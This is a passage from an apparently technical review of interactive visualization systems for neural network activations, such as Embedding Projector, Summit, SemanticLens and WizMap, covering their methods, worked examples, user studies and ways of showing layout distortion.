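An interactive system can show several linked plots of one network, so that selecting a point in one highlights it in the others. It also lets the viewer change what the map shows. On a static map of 50,000 activation vectors, the labels and level of detail are fixed, and a viewer who wants to know what is in a particular clump has to go back to the data.

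### What interaction adds to a map

In *Embedding Projector*, Smilkov, Reif and colleagues (2016) described a Google browser tool that already had most of the operations found in later systems. They learned from informal interviews with coworkers that people wanted to inspect a point's nearest neighbours, find large clusters and find meaningful directions. The tool accepts any set of vectors, including activation vectors, and projects them with PCA or t-SNE. Clicking a point lists its nearest neighbours in the original space and highlights them on the map. A text search selects all points with matching labels.

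A user can also isolate some of the points and project them again. Suppose a layer's activations have a variance of 100 along a direction that separates animals from vehicles, 50 along one that separates indoor from outdoor scenes, and 4 along one for fur length. A PCA map of all the points shows the two largest differences and hides fur length. If the user isolates the outdoor animals, those two differences mostly disappear, and fur length can become the main axis. But a selection drawn by hand around a cluster includes any false neighbours that the first layout put there. Selecting points by search or by their distance in the original activation space avoids this.

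For meaningful directions, the user enters two searches. The tool averages the vectors that match each search and uses the difference as an axis:

$$u = \bar x_B - \bar x_A, \qquad \text{position of } x = x\cdot u$$

For phrases common in emails, an axis of this kind showed a surprisingly regular relationship between those ending in full stops and those ending in exclamation marks.

Zooming is most useful when it changes what the map shows as well as its size. Some of the Distill atlases split their cells as the reader zooms in, and later tools replace broad labels with narrower ones.

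### Inputs, classes and neurons

Kahng, Andrews and colleagues (2017) developed *ACTIVIS* at Facebook over twelve months with more than 15 of the company's engineers, researchers and data scientists. The system links a t-SNE map to a table of activations. Each column is a neuron, and each row is either one input or the average of a subset that the user defines, such as all questions containing "where". To get the averages, the system computes $S^\top A$ and divides each row by the size of its subset, where $A$ has one row of activations per input and $S$ has a 1 wherever an input belongs to a subset. For a subset of two questions with activations (4, 0) and (2, 0), the row is (3, 0).

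Hovering over a row highlights its inputs on the t-SNE map. This gives some indication of whether they form one compact group or several scattered ones, which the average alone can't show.

Hohman, Park and colleagues (2019), in *SUMMIT*, mapped the 1,000 ImageNet classes instead of individual inputs. For each layer of InceptionV1, their system does the following:

1. Find each channel's largest activation anywhere in an image.
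2. Record the most active channels, up to 3% of the image's total.
3. For each class, count how many images recorded each channel.
4. Treat these counts as the class's vector and project the classes with UMAP.

Selecting a class opens a graph of its important channels and the connections between them. To find the connections, Summit splits each convolution into the contributions of the previous layer's channels and counts how often each contribution is among the five largest. It then uses Personalized PageRank, an algorithm that ranks nodes by their links to other important nodes, to choose which channels to show. Hohman and colleagues call this an attribution graph, but it doesn't estimate effects on a logit. It also leaves out inhibition, because it keeps only the largest contributions.

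The graph for "tench", a freshwater fish, contained many detectors for fingers, hands and people, but none for fish or scales before layer mixed4d. Hohman and colleagues then found that most of the training photographs showed a person holding the fish. For comparison, they examined the graph for lionfish, which people rarely hold because its spines are venomous, and found no detectors for people. The comparison is good evidence that the network learned to associate hands with tench. Removing the hands from photographs would show how much the classification depends on them.

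*NeuroCartography* (Park, Das and colleagues, 2021) groups neurons that detect the same concept and separately maps which concepts occur together, so detectors for a dog's face and a dog's tail can be close on the map without being in the same group. To form the groups, the system first finds neurons that share many of their 200 most activating images, then splits them according to whether they respond to the same parts of those images. This split separates neurons for cars from neurons for roads.

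Comparing every pair of neurons would be slow, so NeuroCartography uses hashing, which assigns similar neurons to the same bucket with high probability. If $s$ is the number of images two neurons share divided by the number on either list, the probability that they share at least one bucket in the first step is

$$1-(1-s^3)^{2000}$$

If two neurons share 36 of their 200 images, $s$ is about 0.1 and the probability is 86%. If they share only eight, the probability is under 2%, so the system can ignore most unrelated pairs.

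Users can also switch on a group of neurons without an image and see which later neurons respond. Park and colleagues activated a "dog face" group this way and traced its connections to several breeds. On the map, neurons that respond to watermarks were far from all the others, probably because watermarks appear on every kind of photograph.

### From an overview to a tested hypothesis

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, followed one analysis from a map to an experiment. Their system describes each neuron using a separate model that matches images with text, such as CLIP. It collects about 30 images that strongly activate the neuron, crops them to the relevant part, and averages the vectors that the second model gives them. If $\vartheta$ is this average, $t$ is the vector for a search term and $t_0$ is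 the vector for an empty text, the neuron's search score is

$$\cos(\vartheta, t) - \cos(\vartheta, t_0)$$

Suppose one neuron has a cosine similarity of 0.26 with "palm tree" and 0.20 with the empty text, while another has 0.28 and 0.25. Subtracting the empty-text similarity leaves 0.06 for the first neuron and 0.03 for the second, so the first ranks higher. The second loses more in the subtraction because it is similar to almost any text.

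The researchers studied a ResNet50 classifier. They began with an overview, a UMAP map of one layer's neurons with animals on the left and transport in the centre. They then examined which groups of neurons contributed to the class "ox". One group detected wheels, apparently because many of the training photographs show ox-carts. Some influential neurons matched none of the labels on the researchers' list. The researchers inspected these neurons' images by hand and found neurons for palm trees, watermarks and Indian people, all of which often appear in the photographs of oxen.

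To test these cues, Dreyer and colleagues generated images that contained a person, a cart or palm trees but no ox, and compared the network's "ox" logits for these images with those for real photographs of oxen. With one cue at a time, the AUC was above 0.98, so a photograph of an ox almost always had the higher logit. When the generated images contained all three cues, "ox" was among the network's top five guesses for more than half of them, though the real photographs still usually had the higher logit (AUC 0.91). Comparing pairs of images that differ in only one cue would be a stricter test, since a generated scene may also include fields or other things associated with oxen.

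The map played a modest part in this. Search scores and contributions come from the original vectors, and a sorted list would also have shown the unexpected neurons, which were the ones that matched no label. Closeness in this space also reflects meaning rather than function, so, as Dreyer and colleagues point out, a zebra's stripes and a striped fish may be close together even if the network uses them very differently.

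A second analysis shows why finding suspicious neurons may not be enough to fix a model. In a classifier for skin cancer, the system found neurons for rulers, plasters and reddened skin. The researchers removed 40 of the layer's 512 neurons, but adding a red tint still reduced accuracy on images without melanoma by more than 20%, apparently because the network had other ways to use the cues. Retraining the model on images with these cues added at random worked much better.

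### Millions of points in a browser

UMAP can take minutes or hours to lay out a large dataset, but moving smoothly around the map requires about 60 frames per second, or 17 milliseconds per frame. Most systems therefore compute the layout once and only redraw it as the user moves. ActiVis also reduces the work done in advance by computing activations only for layers that a model's developer selects, and it shows a sample of about 1,000 inputs by default.

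A graphics processor can draw many points at the same time. *Embedding Atlas* (Ren, Hohman and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool from Apple that uses the graphics processor through the browser. On a laptop, it drew 4 million points at 60 frames per second and more than 10 million at 25. The tool links the map to charts and a table, so filtering one filters the others. In a demonstration with 196,630 wine reviews, selecting three countries left 140,732 points highlighted.

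Points can overlap however fast they are drawn. The test window was 1,600 pixels on each side, or 2.56 million pixels in total, which is fewer than the number of points. To deal with this, Embedding Atlas can draw density contours, like the height lines on a hiking map. The program replaces each point with a small smooth bump, adds up the bumps and draws lines where the total is equal. The contours show how crowded the layout is, which for t-SNE and UMAP can differ greatly from how crowded the original space is.

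*WizMap* (Wang, Hohman and Chau, 2023) combines contours with labels that change as the user zooms. The program computes the density on a 200 by 200 grid, so the contours take no longer to draw for a million points than for a thousand. For the labels, it divides the map into four square tiles, each of those into four more, and so on. It counts the words in the smallest tiles and adds these counts to label larger ones.

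WizMap labels each tile with words that are common there but rare elsewhere, using a version of the standard TF-IDF score. In its simplest form, the score is a word's count in the tile multiplied by $\ln(N/n)$, where $N$ is the number of tiles and $n$ is the number that contain the word. With 64 tiles, a word that occurs 200 times in one tile but appears in all of them scores 0. A word that occurs 50 times in one tile and appears in only four tiles scores 50 ln 16, or about 139. WizMap labelled 1.8 million texts at three levels of detail in about 55 seconds on a laptop.

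As with an activation atlas, the result depends on the grid. A cluster that lies across a border may get two labels, and a tile that contains two clusters may get one label that mixes them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are sensitive to tile size. Embedding Atlas labels dense clusters instead, but it finds them on the flattened map. If UMAP has split a group in two, each half can get its own label, which makes the false division look more convincing.

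### Do the systems help people?

Papers on these systems more often report what the software can do than whether it improves people's conclusions. The papers on WizMap and Embedding Atlas leave user studies to future work. Hohman and colleagues planned a long-term study of Summit but reported only their own analyses. The table lists studies of the other systems with human participants, along with one from *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026), which presents a tool for explaining parts of language models to non-experts.

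| System | Participants | Task | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActiVis | 3 engineers and data scientists | exploring their own models in 60-minute sessions | nothing |
| NeuroCartography | 244 crowd workers | picking out related neurons from sets of six | hand-picked and random groups |
| SemanticLens | more than 218 crowd workers | judging neurons' example images | computed scores |
| ELIA | 18 computer science students | rating three pages and answering nine questions | students with more or less experience |

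The ActiVis sessions were expert case studies. One participant noticed that some neurons were never active and decided to change the training settings. Another found words that affected the classifier more or less than he expected. Such sessions can show that experts find a tool useful for their own work, but Kahng and colleagues don't report whether the new settings improved the model or whether the participants could have found the same things with their usual tools.

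The NeuroCartography experiment was controlled, but it tested the groups of neurons, not the interface. Workers saw example images for six neurons and chose which neurons, if any, belonged together. In most sets, five neurons came from one group and the sixth was an intruder. Workers wrongly included the intruder 11.8% of the time for the system's groups and 6.1% for groups picked by hand. When all six neurons were random, workers still judged 30.6% of them to be part of a group. The system's groups are therefore fairly coherent, and people readily see groups where there are none.

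An interactive map gives people many opportunities to make this mistake. If one in 20 meaningless regions looks meaningful, someone who inspects 40 meaningless regions has an 87% chance of finding at least one that looks meaningful. Biomedical researchers who tried *LatentVerse* (2026), a platform for examining learned representations of medical data, asked for two features that would help: a way to specify subgroups before the analysis and a way to reproduce the analysis from a script. There were too few participants for a quantitative evaluation, so the paper treats their mostly positive comments as design feedback.

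The SemanticLens study compared automatic measures with people's judgements of how clear or similar neurons' example images were, and found correlations above 0.74. It too did not test the interface.

In the ELIA study, students gave a PCA plot a median rating of 5 out of 5 for clarity, while a heatmap got only 3 for ease of use. The study also tested understanding, and the number of correct answers did not correlate significantly with experience with language models (0.30, *p* = 0.23). The paper suggests that the tool helped beginners catch up. But with 18 people, a correlation would need to be about 0.47 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a real advantage for experienced students. Testing the same questions with and without the tool would measure its effect more directly.

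User studies in this field are usually small. *State of the Art of LLM-Enabled Interaction with Visualization* (2026) reviewed 48 papers on a related subject, tools that use language models to help people work with charts. Of these, 25 included user evaluations, with a median of 12 participants. In nearly all the evaluations, researchers watched people use the system, interviewed them and gave them a questionnaire. This method can reveal confusing controls, but it doesn't require comparing the system with a simpler tool.

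The main texts of the seven papers on the systems from the Embedding Projector to SemanticLens report no test of the whole system against a plain list or a search box. The experts who tried *Explainable Mapper* didn't compare it with a list either. Yet several systems already include such simpler tools, such as Summit's list of classes sorted by similarity to the selected one and SemanticLens's text search. Neuronpedia also lets people search for SAE features without a map, while Concept Explorer and SAE Semantic Explorer rely more on layouts.

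Researchers could plant known flaws in a network and give one group the full system and another the same system without the map. A dozen people would be too few, because even if five of six people found a flaw with the map and only two of six found it without, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The test should also include flaws that nobody would think to search for, because finding these is the main reason to have a map.

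### Showing distortion to the viewer

The Embedding Projector highlights a selected point's nearest neighbours in the original space, which also helps reveal errors in the map. If a highlighted point appears far from the selected one, the layout has separated two neighbours. If a point beside the selected one isn't highlighted, the two may be false neighbours. This works for one point at a time, so it is good for checking a suspected error but not for finding the worst regions of the map.

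Other designs show errors across the whole map. Karpathy coloured the seams between photographs by the distance between them in the original space, and SAE Semantic Explorer puts a ball mapper graph beside a UMAP map so that users can notice inconsistencies between the two. Meneses and colleagues describe NNInv, which trains a network to predict the original vector for any position on the map. Where a small step on the map produces a large change in the predicted vector, the map has compressed the original space, and a background colour can mark these areas. The colour may be unreliable in empty areas, where the network had no points to learn from.

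Local stretching can also be drawn as an ellipse. In the earlier FADEx example, the map doubled differences in one of the first two neurons and halved them in the other, so a small circle in the plane of those neurons would become an ellipse four times as long as it is wide. The ellipse can make a map look accurate when it is wrong. If the map preserved differences in those two neurons but removed differences in the third, the ellipse would be a circle, although points that differed greatly in the third neuron would lie on top of each other. A display of stretching therefore also needs to show false neighbours.

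It is less clear whether such displays change what people conclude. Nylund and colleagues had not yet tested their displays of variation between runs, and none of the papers on the seven systems reports a test of this question. An experiment could show people maps on which some gaps between clusters are real and others come from the layout, with the distortion display turned on for only half of the participants. A useful display would make people reject more of the false gaps while still accepting the real ones. If they rejected both equally often, the display would only have made them more suspicious of maps.
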